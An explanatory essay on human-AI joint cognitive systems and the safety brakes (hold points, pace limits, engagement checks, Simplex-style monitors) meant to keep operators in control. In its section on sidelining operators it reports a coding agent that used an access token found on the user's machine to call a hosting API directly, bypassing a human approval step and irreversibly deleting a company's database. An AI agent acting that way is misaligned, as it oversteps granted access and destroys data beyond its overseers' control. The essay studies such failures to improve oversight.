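# Joint cognitive systems of humans and AI, and the automatic safety brakes that keep the operator in charge

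## What a joint cognitive system is, and what a safety brake does

A joint cognitive system is one or more people and the machines they use, analysed as a single system that controls its own behaviour. Examples are a pilot with an autopilot and a benefits officer with a scoring program. The idea grew out of research on nuclear control rooms and other industrial plants. It now applies to loans, welfare payments and software as well, because machines in those fields can produce decisions faster than the people responsible for them can judge. A safety brake is a mechanism that slows, limits or stops an automated system when a set condition is met. Its aim may be to prevent damage or to keep a person in charge, and a brake that achieves one of these aims often does not achieve the other.

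At a hypothetical lender, software issues 1,200 credit decisions a day, and all of them go through one reviewer who works eight hours. That leaves 24 seconds per case, with no breaks. If a proper check (reading the application, comparing it with the income records, and asking whether the score makes sense) takes three minutes, the reviewer can check 160 cases a day, about 13% of them. Checking all 1,200 would take sixty hours a day, or seven and a half reviewers.

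The reviewer's diligence and training make little difference, because they can either check 160 files properly and let the other 1,040 through unchecked, or spend 24 seconds on each file. Either way, the reviewer has only nominal control over the decisions for most applicants.

In draft guidance updated in March 2026, the UK's data protection regulator gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision (ICO, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). Such a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". To provide that involvement, a reviewer should assess each decision while there is still time to change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions between them get no human attention.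 By this test, at least 1,040 of the lender's daily decisions are solely automated, even if a person clicked "approve" on each.

### Where the system ends

In this example, the reviewer is the operator, the person responsible for a system's actions while it runs. A person alone is not a joint cognitive system. According to Baxter's 2011 handbook entry, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, such a system can be a person using an artefact or a group of two or more people. The system's boundary depends on what the analyst wants to find out. *Work with technology*, a book chapter on human–machine systems, gives the example of a control room. Sometimes the walls of the room are the right boundary, but often the analysis has to include management, training, safety policies and software design.

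For the lender, this choice determines where the fault seems to lie. If the system consists of the reviewer and the screen, the problem looks like careless reviewing, and the obvious remedy is to remind the reviewer to be careful. If it also includes the manager who decided that one person would handle 1,200 files, the haste follows from the design. Baxter notes that the field is particularly interested in processes whose pace the user does not set, where time becomes scarce. The lender's queue is one of these processes.

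### In, on and out of the loop

People who write about automation usually describe the operator's role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. An operator in the loop approves each action, an operator on the loop watches and may intervene, and an operator out of the loop does neither. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave an early set of definitions in the debate on robotic weapons. It distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command, weapons that a human can override, and weapons that act with no human input.

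The metaphor is loose, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, tried to replace it with a causal definition. A person is in the loop, and works as a gate, if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, and works as a switch, if the process produces decisions by default but the person could prevent, change or override one. In practice, if everything stops when the person does nothing, they were in the loop, and if the decision still goes through, they were at most on it.

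datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, gives an example of each position. A doctor who confirms a tumour that an AI system has detected on an X-ray is in the loop. A bank analyst who can reverse the system's block on a suspicious transaction is on the loop. A building's climate control runs by itself, with people out of the loop. One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that asks for confirmation before it changes lanes, chooses its own route unless the passenger objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to correct it.

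These labels don't establish whether the person has any real control. Human Rights Watch classed a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Baum and Laux likewise hold that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient, since the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it. The lender's reviewer is in the loop by the causal definition, because no decision is issued without their click, but they can click without first judging the case as they should.

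### Three ways to sideline an operator

Sidelining means leaving an operator nominally in charge without the time, information or authority to change the outcome. It happens in at least three ways, which need different remedies.

One is speed, because the action finishes before the operator can respond. In April 2026 a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks on its own, erased the database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. No human had approved the deletion, and the outage lasted more than thirty hours, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The founder was monitoring the agent at the time but could do nothing about it, according to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountancy body ICAEW. He had full authority over his company's data, but the deletion finished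 before he could intervene.

Another route is volume, when there are more cases than the operator can attend to. The lender has this problem, and so do social media companies. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes content moderators who must judge within seconds whether material flagged by an automated system is harmful. Management can also create the problem by setting too fast a pace. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme that between 2016 and 2019 matched tax records against welfare claims and sent out debt notices, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. Many processed them without a proper review, under performance targets that favoured quantity over accuracy. EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, since the staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the system.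 But the pace management chose also made careful review unlikely.

Finally, an operator may notice an error and have time to act, but lack the authority to overrule the machine. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override the category, but EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

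Users can lose effective authority over a program even when nothing forbids them to override it. Woods's 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, about computer programs that recommend solutions to experts, called this problem a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Users answer for the outcome and may override the program in principle, but in practice they can only accept or reject a finished answer. They may then stop judging each case, either because they never override the program when the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them, or because they find reasons to distrust it and reject everything.

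Real workplaces combine these routes. The Polish advisers also had excessive workloads and too little training, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to assess. Distinguishing the routes still helps when choosing a remedy. Hiring more advisers would not have helped in an office where the manager forbade overrides, and a firmer right of veto would not have helped the founder of PocketOS.

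### Four kinds of brake

Every brake needs a signal to detect, an action to take, and a safe state that the system can fall back to and wait in without doing much harm. For a loan application, the safe state might be a queue, although the delay may harm an applicant whose rent is due. Four kinds of brake cover most proposals for keeping operators in charge.

| Brake | What it senses | What it does | Sidelining it addresses |
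|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The action the system is about to take, compared with a fixed boundary | Blocks the action | None directly; it contains harm that the operator is too slow to prevent |
| Hold point | The system's arrival at a designated step | Makes the system wait for a person's decision | Speed |
| Pace limit | The number of actions, or of cases sent for review, in a given time | Holds back the surplus | Volume |
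| Engagement check | Signs that the operator is attending and judging | Slows or stops the system if those signs are missing | Volume, and plain inattention; it may also expose a lack of authority |

The PocketOS deletion shows that a brake works only on the paths it covers. The database ran on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway's dashboard already had a hold point, where changes waited until a person had seen a list of them and pressed "deploy". The agent did not use the dashboard. According to Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent the delete command straight to the company's programming interface, which carried it out at once and offered no way to undo it.

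Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that deletions through the interface now stay reversible for 48 hours, as deletions through the dashboard already did. This is weaker than a hold point, because the deletion still goes ahead unless someone intervenes. In Baum and Laux's terms, the operator remains on the loop, able to reverse a deletion but not required to approve it first, and now has two days to act. For a rare and drastic action, that may be enough. For 1,200 loans a day, it would only shift the backlog from approving decisions to reviewing them afterwards.

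The same is true of hold points in general. The lender already has one, since every decision waits for the reviewer's click, yet the reviewer is still sidelined. A hold point stops the machine from proceeding on a case before the person approves it, but it doesn't give the reviewer the three minutes each case needs. That requires a pace limit, which counts the cases reaching the reviewer and holds back those beyond a set number. At three minutes a case, the number would be 160 a day. Unless the lender hires more reviewers or finds another route for the rest, 1,040 applicants wait.

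Even a reviewer with enough time may not use it. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver was not overloaded, but according to investigators she was watching a television show on her phone. EDPS reports that US crash investigators faulted Uber's design as well as the driver, because the design did not adequately ensure that she was overseeing the car. An engagement check is meant to catch this kind of inattention. In a car, it could follow the driver's gaze and stop the vehicle if the driver looked away for too long. In an office, it could time the reviews or plant known errors among real cases to measure how many the reviewer catches.

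Brakes do least to protect the operator's authority. A hold point gives the operator the technical power to say no, but a manager can still punish them for using it. An engagement check might at least reveal the problem. If reviewers pass planted errors that they privately recognise, the low catch rate shows that something is wrong, though not whether the cause is fatigue or fear. The organisation then has to fix the problem.

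Hard limits are somewhat different because they may protect the outcome without strengthening the operator's role. Automatic emergency braking, which works much like a hard limit, can prevent a collision without giving the driver any more control. Similarly, if the lender forbids its software to approve any loan above £5,000, some borrowers will avoid a ruinous debt, but the reviewer will still have 24 seconds for each file.

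This is arguably another kind of human control. Baum and Laux count a person as on the loop in an "anticipatory" way if they can adjust the conditions that trigger the emergency brake and revise them with experience, because the person then shapes the range of permitted actions in advance instead of judging each one. They think this may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly for anyone to supervise step by step. The ICO guidance is stricter about decisions on individuals. Designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, and a person must be involved before the decision affects the individual. A lender that relied only on well-chosen limits might therefore do little damage but still have nobody who had judged the applicant's case.

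### Four views and where they part

Whether that would be acceptable depends on what one wants the operator for, and there are four broad views. On the team view, which comes from Woods and his colleagues, designers should treat the person and the machine as one system and judge it by how well the two perform together. On the engineering view, the machine should have automatic limits around it so that safety does not depend on anyone's reaction time. On the accountability view, a person must be able to stop a decision that seriously affects someone, and must answer for it. On the efficiency view, the machine should decide wherever it does better than people. Supporters of this last view can cite benefits listed in ICO's *What is ADM?*, including quicker decisions and less variation between decision-makers.

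These views overlap, and a sensible engineer could hold parts of all four. They part on four questions that evidence can at least narrow.

- Do people catch the machine's errors when they have the time and the right to do so? If they mostly do not, a reviewer adds delay and a signature, and the efficiency view gains.
- Do approval steps and forced pauses improve judgement, or do people learn to click through them? The team and accountability views both need some version of the pause to work.
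- Do brakes cause harm of their own, by stopping a system at the wrong moment or by keeping people waiting for something they urgently need? This weighs most heavily on the engineering view.
- Do brakes last once an organisation is under pressure for speed? A pace limit of 160 cases a day is a number in a settings file, and the manager who wanted 1,200 may be able to change it.

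## The team view: design the person and the machine as one system

On the team view, the system that the designer has to get right includes the manager who can change the lender's pace limit, as well as the reviewer, the scoring program and the daily target. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who began working together in 1979, set out this approach in a 1983 article, "Cognitive Systems Engineering: New wine in new bottles", and in two books called *Joint Cognitive Systems*, one on theory (2005) and one on cases (2006). Baxter traces the approach to three problems in the 1970s. Computers were making industrial plants more complex. Companies were introducing them badly, which led to more failures, such as the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Engineers also relied on models that treated people as fairly simple processors of information.

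The central claim is that a competent person and a reliable machine can still perform badly together, because each changes the work the other has to do. Testing them separately would miss this.

### What makes a system cognitive, and what makes it joint

Hollnagel and Woods changed their definition of a cognitive system. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) quotes the 1983 version, which describes a cognitive system as goal-oriented, "based on symbol manipulation", and able to plan and modify its actions using knowledge of itself and its surroundings. By 2005 they had dropped the symbols and the knowledge, and defined it as a system that can change its behaviour based on experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends", according to *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of both books. Entropy here means disorder, so an anti-entropic end is a form of order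 that the system maintains against disturbances, as a pilot keeps an aircraft level in gusty air.

The later definition lets an analyst study a system without first settling how a mind or program works. Organisations, most living things and some machines meet this definition.

Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding cognitive work*, reports that the 2005 book defines a joint cognitive system as a cognitive system combined with at least one other cognitive system, or with an object or rule that it uses in its work. The machine therefore doesn't have to be intelligent. The reviewer and the lender's scoring program form a joint system even if the program never learns from experience. Rules count as "social artefacts", so the target of 1,200 decisions a day is part of the system, just as the screen is.

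The system's boundary again depends on the purpose of the analysis. If the lender's purpose is to issue decisions on time, the system need only include the credit department. If it is to lend only to people who can repay, the system must also include whoever sees the defaults months later, because otherwise it can't learn from them and change how it lends.

### Co-agency and interaction

Most research on people and machines studies their interaction, the signals that pass between them. Hollnagel and Woods preferred "co-agency," in which the person and the machine produce one result together and the analyst starts from that result. As *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out, they did not deny that the two are physically separate, but thought it more important to describe how they function as one.

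The two approaches could lead to opposite verdicts on the lender. A study of interaction might pass the design because the text is legible and the "approve" button is easy to reach. A study of co-agency might take a hundred applications whose correct outcomes are known and count how many the lender decides correctly, including on a day when the income records are unavailable.

The preference for co-agency comes with a criticism of what Hollnagel calls the substitution principle, the assumption that a machine can take over one step of the work and leave the rest unchanged. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that this holds only if the parts don't affect one another. They cite a study by Cook and Woods of operating rooms with a new system for monitoring heart patients. The equipment worked partly because staff did work that its designers had not planned. Before each operation, they had to trace which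 sensor fed which channel, label and zero the channels, and call up a particular window. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to rebuild it every time, and without it they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure.

Accident statistics count human errors but tend to leave out such contributions. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, cite a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. The figure relies on the pilots' own reports, and "safety-critical" can cover a lot. But Johnson and Vera estimate that if even one in ten thousand of those situations could have ended in an accident, there would be accidents every day without the pilots.

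Hollnagel and Woods also distinguished two ways a tool can mediate between a person and their work. It can amplify what the person can do, which they called an embodiment relation, or it can interpret the work for them, which they called a "hermeneutic" relation. The stated purpose of cognitive systems engineering was to build amplifiers. Bade quotes Hollnagel and Woods's worry that operators who depend on an interpreter may end up with "representation-dependent shallow knowledge". A reviewer who sees a score of 640 and little else knows the applicant only through the tool's interpretation.

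Hollnagel and Dekker explain formally how an interface can narrow the person's role. A machine of the simplest kind has a set of internal states *S*, a set of inputs *I*, and two rules:

next state = λ(*s*, *i*)  
output = δ(*s*, *i*)

Here *s* is the current state and *i* is the input. If the person does something the rules don't cover, the machine does nothing or falls back to a default. If the machine misclassifies the input, it may end up in a state that nobody anticipated. So for the pair to work, the person has to choose from the designer's list, and in that respect has to behave like a machine too. A reviewer might think an application is probably sound but find the employer's letter odd. If the screen offers only "approve" and "reject", the reviewer can't enter that judgment. Woods put the general point as a law of cooperation, which Bade quotes: "It's not cooperation, if either you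 do it all or I do it all."

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes the best-known argument for designing the person and the machine together. She wrote mainly about process industries, where a control-room operator was expected to step in if the automatic controls failed.

Her argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and tries to get rid of them. But the designer's own errors can be a major source of operating problems, and the designer can automate only the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody designed as a job, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when something goes wrong.

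Taking over needs manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Skill fades without use, so a former expert who has only been monitoring may now control the plant like a novice. They then have trouble telling whether the swings come from a fault or from their own corrections. The takeover also comes when something is already wrong with the plant and the work demands more skill than usual.

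Taking over from the automation also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of how the process behaves, which people learn by acting on it and seeing what follows. They recall best what they use often, so classroom teaching on its own does little. Bainbridge reported some concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. The second is knowledge of what the process is doing at the moment. Manual operators sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to respond at once to an alarm has no time to do this and acts on minimal information.

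Studies of vigilance suggested that even highly motivated people can't attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a person. A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If human judgement was too weak to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

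Automatic control can conceal a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, a controller that refills it keeps the level normal until it can't keep up, and the operator then has to deal with a much worse leak. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Where a person must follow a machine's decisions in detail, she wanted the machine to use methods and work at a rate the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

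To remedy lost skill, she proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. The final irony was that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies rather than her own experiments. Some parts of her argument apply to office work better than others. The lender's reviewer gets a new file every 24 seconds, so the problem of watching an unchanging display hardly arises. Loss of practice is still a problem, because a reviewer who has only ever approved scored applications has never had to judge one from the income records alone, and will have to when the scoring program breaks down.

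### How time governs control

The operator Bainbridge describes loses control partly for lack of time, and Hollnagel's contextual control model is meant to describe how that happens. In the model, control is a loop in which people act on their understanding of a situation, their actions and outside disturbances produce events, and feedback from those events changes their understanding. The loop is more or less orderly depending on factors such as competence, the interface and support from the organisation, but above all on how much time people believe they have.

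Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues used criteria from the 2005 book to classify airline crews. The table follows those criteria.

| Mode | Goals | Time as people perceive it | Evaluation of results | Basis for choosing an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
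| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

To keep control, an operator has to evaluate the situation, choose a response and carry it out before the process reaches a point of no return:

*T*(evaluate) + *T*(choose) + *T*(act) ≤ *T*(available)

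In a hypothetical gas network, pressure must stay above 10 bar. It is at 16 bar and falling by 0.5 bar a minute, which leaves 12 minutes before it reaches the limit. The operator needs five minutes to work out the cause, three to choose a response and two to carry it out, ten in all. They can follow a plan with two minutes to spare, which is roughly tactical control.

Suppose instead that the operator notices nothing until an alarm sounds at 13 bar, leaving six minutes for ten minutes' work. The operator falls into opportunistic control, glancing at the display for a minute and spending two more on the response that worked last time. This time it is wrong, and it doubles the rate of fall to 1 bar a minute. After these three minutes the pressure is 11.5 bar and the limit is 90 seconds away. Any response takes two minutes to carry out, so even the right one would now come too late. From here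 the operator is likely to try things at random.

A brake could change this outcome without solving the problem. If it halved the original rate of fall at 13 bar, for example by cutting supply to a customer with a back-up fuel, the operator would have 12 minutes to do the full ten minutes of work.

### Tests of the model

Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, in *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, had 24 teams of four run a simulated gas network. Each person controlled one of four regions, and the team had to meet changing demand while keeping pressures between 10 and 38 bar and the overall flow steady. Half the teams sat together, and half worked in separate rooms with telephones and video links. Half saw a three-dimensional picture of the network, and the other half saw an abstract display, a polygon that became irregular as the region drifted from its best state. After an hour's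 training, each team worked for about an hour, and a researcher assigned every minute of the recordings to one of the four modes.

Hollnagel's model predicts that people usually move between neighbouring modes, for example from tactical to opportunistic before reaching scrambled. The researchers counted 280 changes of mode, and 275 fitted this pattern. Of the other five, two went straight from strategic to opportunistic and three from tactical to scrambled. Hollnagel had allowed for some jumps between tactical and scrambled control, so those three are weak evidence against the model.

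Sitting together also seemed to help. Both groups of co-located teams spent more time in tactical control than the separated teams with the abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than the separated teams with the three-dimensional display. At the start of some trials, members of separated teams said nothing to each other for several minutes.

The 275 out of 280 is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because if a team slides from calm to panic over several minutes, a minute-by-minute record will probably show the modes in between, whether or not the model explains anything. The person coding the tapes also knew the four modes and their order. A second researcher coded three of the 24 tapes, and the two sets of codes correlated well (0.79), but this kind of correlation measures agreement about order and can be high even when the coders disagree about the exact mode. More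 important for safety brakes, the experiment doesn't test the model's main claim about time, because Stanton and colleagues varied where people sat and what they saw, but not how much time they had.

*Adaptive Decision-Making Under Pressure* (2026) reports an experiment in which 37 people played an air traffic control game in three sessions at four levels of difficulty. The players felt they had fewer mental resources to spare as the game got harder, and more as they gained experience. They also reported more planned modes of control when they had more resources and more experience. Both measures came from questionnaires, so they record how the players thought they were working.

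Woltjer and colleagues studied professional airline crews in a full flight simulator. In one scenario, a Boeing 747 had to abandon its landing in high wind and poor visibility, its autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two others. Industry experts scored each crew on how many of the expected actions it took. The researchers separately judged the control modes of nine crews from the upper and lower ends of the scores. Crews in more planned modes generally scored higher.

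The crews' own decisions affected how much time they had. One crew turned early towards the runway and left itself too little time to deal with the engines. It took 14% of the expected actions for managing the engines and 13% of those for the second approach. Another crew first made time to evaluate the situation, and took 71% and 75%. This suggests that a good brake would help operators create time, as well as warn them that it is running out.

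These results show an association among a few crews, and Woltjer and colleagues reported no statistical test because they did not think the two scales were comparable. The researchers and the experts also judged much the same behaviour, so some agreement was likely. In a second scenario, on an Airbus A330, the crews that diverted to Brussels generally planned further ahead and scored better for anticipation than those that returned to Amsterdam. But one of the six items in that score was whether the crew avoided landing at Amsterdam, so the crews that diverted scored better partly because they diverted.

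### What a machine partner must offer, and what this asks of a brake

A 2004 article by Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues on making automation a "team player" is the usual starting point for requirements on the machine. Three of them apply directly to brakes. The machine should be observable, so people can see what it is doing and how close it is to trouble; predictable, so they can plan around it; and directable, so they can change what it does while it is running.

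Johnson and Vera base such requirements on interdependence. They compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet, where the notes are the same but each player must also follow the other and give cues the other can pick up. Similarly, a warning is useful only to a person who has the time and means to take it in. Some support between partners is strictly necessary, such as coordinating the use of a shared resource. Other support is optional but valuable, such as reporting progress or mentioning that something unexpected has happened.

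For a brake, observability means that operators can see how much control they have left. A display that reads "16 bar" leaves the gas operator to work this out, whereas "12 minutes to the limit at the present rate" shows it directly. The lender's display would compare the review time left in the day with the time needed for the waiting files.

The time condition also says when a warning should come. It has to come at least as early as the operator's total response time, so the warning level is the limit plus the rate of change multiplied by that time:

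10 bar + (0.5 bar a minute × 10 minutes) = 15 bar

An alarm at 13 bar is therefore four minutes late. If the pressure falls faster, the alarm level has to be higher, so a fixed alarm that works on an ordinary day may come too late when the pressure drops quickly. The ten-minute figure should come from tests with operators who are out of practice, since they are the ones who will have to respond.

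A brake is predictable only if the operator knows in advance what sets it off and what it will do. Similarly, Bainbridge argues that when a computer takes over some of a person's tasks, and people don't know which tasks it is handling and how, the same confusion arises as in a human team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* illustrates directability with an example from military transport. A program generated schedules, but they were usually out of date because circumstances and the commander's priorities kept changing. When planners could adjust the program's parameters and add their own options, they considered a wider range of solutions than they might have found alone. Similarly, a directable brake would let an operator slow one part of the process or extend a pause, while a cruder one offers only "stop" and "resume".

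Bainbridge's operators spent a quarter of an hour or more getting a feel for the plant, so a brake should hand over control gradually. If it disconnects the automatic controls and sounds a horn, the operator has full responsibility before they understand the situation. It would be better to slow the process and keep it stable while the person catches up. Gradual handover is compatible with Bainbridge's demand that machines fail obviously, and with her rejection of "graceful degradation", a slow decline in performance, as an aim for computers, provided the operator is told at once that something has failed and then takes over piece by piece.

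Help of this kind can make overall performance worse. Bainbridge mentions a study in which a computer aid did so because operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well. Gradual handover is also impossible when a failure takes only seconds. For failures that fast, as in some nuclear reactors, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If nobody could build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. The deletion of PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so on her reasoning a better display for the founder would have been the wrong remedy.

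### Whether engineers can test for it

An engineer could fairly complain that "design the pair as one system" is not a testable requirement. The experience of Woltjer and colleagues supports the complaint. They found the number of goals, one of the model's criteria, too hard to define in practice and did not use it as a main indicator. For a related model with layers of control, they tried three and five layers before settling on four. They also stress that useful analysis takes considerable knowledge of aircraft and flight operations. A company working to a release date may lack both that knowledge and the time to acquire it.

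Defenders reply that each design is a hypothesis about how people will work with it, which can be tested by building it and seeing whether the hypothesis holds. In Sanderson's account, researchers collect records of people at work, look for patterns across cases, and state them in general terms, for example that experts cope with complexity by preparing for likely situations. They then predict how a new tool will change the work and try it with qualified people on realistic tasks. In one such study, Vicente compared two displays for controlling a heating process. Only one followed a theory of how operators handle unexpected disturbances, so the results could count against the theory.

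Researchers have also tried to standardise the scoring. Palmqvist, Bergström and Henriqson developed a protocol that uses observation and questionnaires to place a team in one of Hollnagel's four modes for each time interval. A newer method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how well the person and machine perform together.

The reply succeeds for particular designs. A buyer could set a pass-or-fail test requiring, for instance, that in 19 out of 20 trials an operator who has not touched the controls for a month evaluates, chooses and acts within the time the warning allows. But someone has to write a new test for each workplace, with its own tasks and times, and passing it is weak evidence about situations the testers didn't think of. The result also stops being reliable if the organisation uses the margin to increase output, as Hollnagel and Woods expected organisations to do.

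### The word "teammate", and recent work on AI

Other critics object to calling software a teammate. A teammate can make a commitment, notice that a colleague is struggling and take part of the blame, and software probably does none of these things in the full sense. The word could also lead people to trust software as they would a colleague. Johnson and Vera invite this criticism when they write of technology's "social competence". Hollnagel and Dekker partly concede it. They hold that any description of a person and a machine together must use the same terms for both, and that keeping human qualities in the description leads to "a kind of forced anthropomorphism".

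Co-agency needs no such assumption, since it describes what a pair achieves and leaves open what each member is. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* similarly describes collaboration as people and machines solving problems together, with tasks moving between them as circumstances change, and explicitly doesn't equate machines with people. The founders were also sceptical that machines could adapt to people as colleagues do. In a passage that Bade quotes, the 2005 book argues that people can adapt to one another because they are "models of each other", and that artefacts are not good models of their users. Current language models adjust to a user's wording far better than any software of that time, but it is less clear whether they can tell that a tired reviewer has stopped reading. The requirements of the previous section still hold if one drops the word "teammate", because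 a display can show a margin whether or not it is regarded as a colleague.

The same paper uses the framework to argue against a purely supervisory role for people who work with AI. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell, at least in time, whether a computer's surprising move was brilliant or a blunder. A person in that position can't give meaningful approval. But AI systems also fail and make things up, so they shouldn't be left to run alone in unpredictable settings. The paper therefore considers the usual scales of automation, which run from fully manual to fully automatic, too narrow for such work. It recommends that designers let people and machines contribute to the same task, each supplying information that the other lacks.

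It also extends the analysis beyond one person with one machine. In its example, ambulance dispatchers in a control centre each cover part of a region, while drivers see conditions on the road. A tool that sped up one dispatcher's choices could still lead two dispatchers to assign the same ambulance, or send a driver down a road the driver knows is blocked. This hypothetical example shows where a designer using the framework would look for problems, but no one has yet shown that the resulting design saves time or lives.

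## The engineering view: put automatic limits around the machine

Safety engineers start from failures like the nine-second PocketOS deletion. A person needs a second or more to react to a simple warning, and minutes to diagnose an unfamiliar one. Training and better displays can shorten these times but cannot eliminate them. If a hazard develops faster than the operator can respond, protection that depends on the operator will fail, however skilled the operator is. Engineers therefore hold that such hazards need an automatic brake that is simple and independent of the controller it guards.

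The brake should be simple because engineers have to verify it. Nobody can check every state of a modern flight controller, but a rule that compares a pressure with a limit has few states to check. The brake should also be independent of the controller, because a fault that disables the controller might otherwise disable the brake too. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum's *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* distinguishes the complexity that a problem has even in its simplest complete version from the complexity that programmers add in solving it. Separation reduces the first kind because the safety system has a smaller problem to solve. A plant's controller has to follow demand and save fuel, while its safety system may only have to shut the plant down when the pressure is too high.

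### Stopping distance and the operator's window

A vehicle with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take hold. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², braking takes 40 m. An automatic system that responds in 0.1 seconds adds 2 m, and a driver who responds in 1.5 seconds adds 30 m. The automatic system can therefore start responding as late as 42 m from the obstacle, but a driver needs a warning at least 70 m from it.

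The 28 m between these points is the operator's window, in which the driver has a warning and the automatic brake has not yet acted. At 20 m/s it lasts 1.4 seconds, slightly less than the driver's response time, so a driver who gets the warning at exactly 70 m will start braking just as the automatic brake takes hold. The driver has time to react, but not to decide whether the object ahead is a child or a plastic bag. Allowing two more seconds for that decision would require a warning at 110 m.

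Higher speed reduces this time because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The table assumes sensors that detect an obstacle at 100 m.

| Speed | Braking distance | Latest automatic trigger | Latest warning to the driver | Time from detection to automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 11 m | 25 m | 8.9 s |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 42 m | 70 m | 2.9 s |
| 25 m/s | 62.5 m | 65 m | 100 m | 1.4 s |
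| 30 m/s | 90 m | 93 m | 135 m | 0.2 s |

At 25 m/s the driver can stop in time only if warned at the moment of detection. At 30 m/s the driver can't stop in time, but the automatic brake still can, with 7 m to spare. A fleet manager who raised the speed from 25 to 30 m/s would therefore leave stopping in time to the brake, even though the driver's job description stayed the same, and the change might not appear in the collision record. A speed cap would do more than a louder warning to keep the driver in charge.

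### The Simplex architecture

All this assumes that the brake is more trustworthy than the controller it overrides. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, designed Simplex to meet this condition when the main controller is too complex to verify. Simplex is the usual model for runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex controller before the system crosses a safety limit.

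Sha (2001) began by questioning a common belief, that building software in several different versions makes it robust. He asked how reliability depends on a program's complexity and on the resources available to develop it. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on his, gives the standard formula for the probability that a system runs for a time *t* without failing:

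*R*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*)

As a rough illustration, suppose that the failure rate λ rises in proportion to complexity and falls in proportion to development effort. A team puts its whole budget into one complex controller and gets a failure rate of 0.1 a year, which means a 90% chance of a year without failure. If the team instead splits the budget equally among three versions and combines their outputs by majority vote, each version has a failure rate of 0.3 a year. The chance that at least two of the three work all year is then only 83%, even if they fail independently.

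Now suppose the team spends 30% of the budget on a backup with a tenth of the complexity, and the rest on the main controller. The main controller has an 87% chance of surviving the year and the backup about 97%, so the chance that both fail is about 0.4%. This again assumes that failures are independent, and also that a monitor always switches correctly, so the system's reliability now depends heavily on the monitor.

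Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the monitor's rule. For each command it runs as follows:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates the state to which the command would lead.
3. If that state is within the stability margin, the command goes through, even if nobody can tell whether it was the best one.
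4. If the command might lead to instability, the monitor rejects it and the simple backup takes control.

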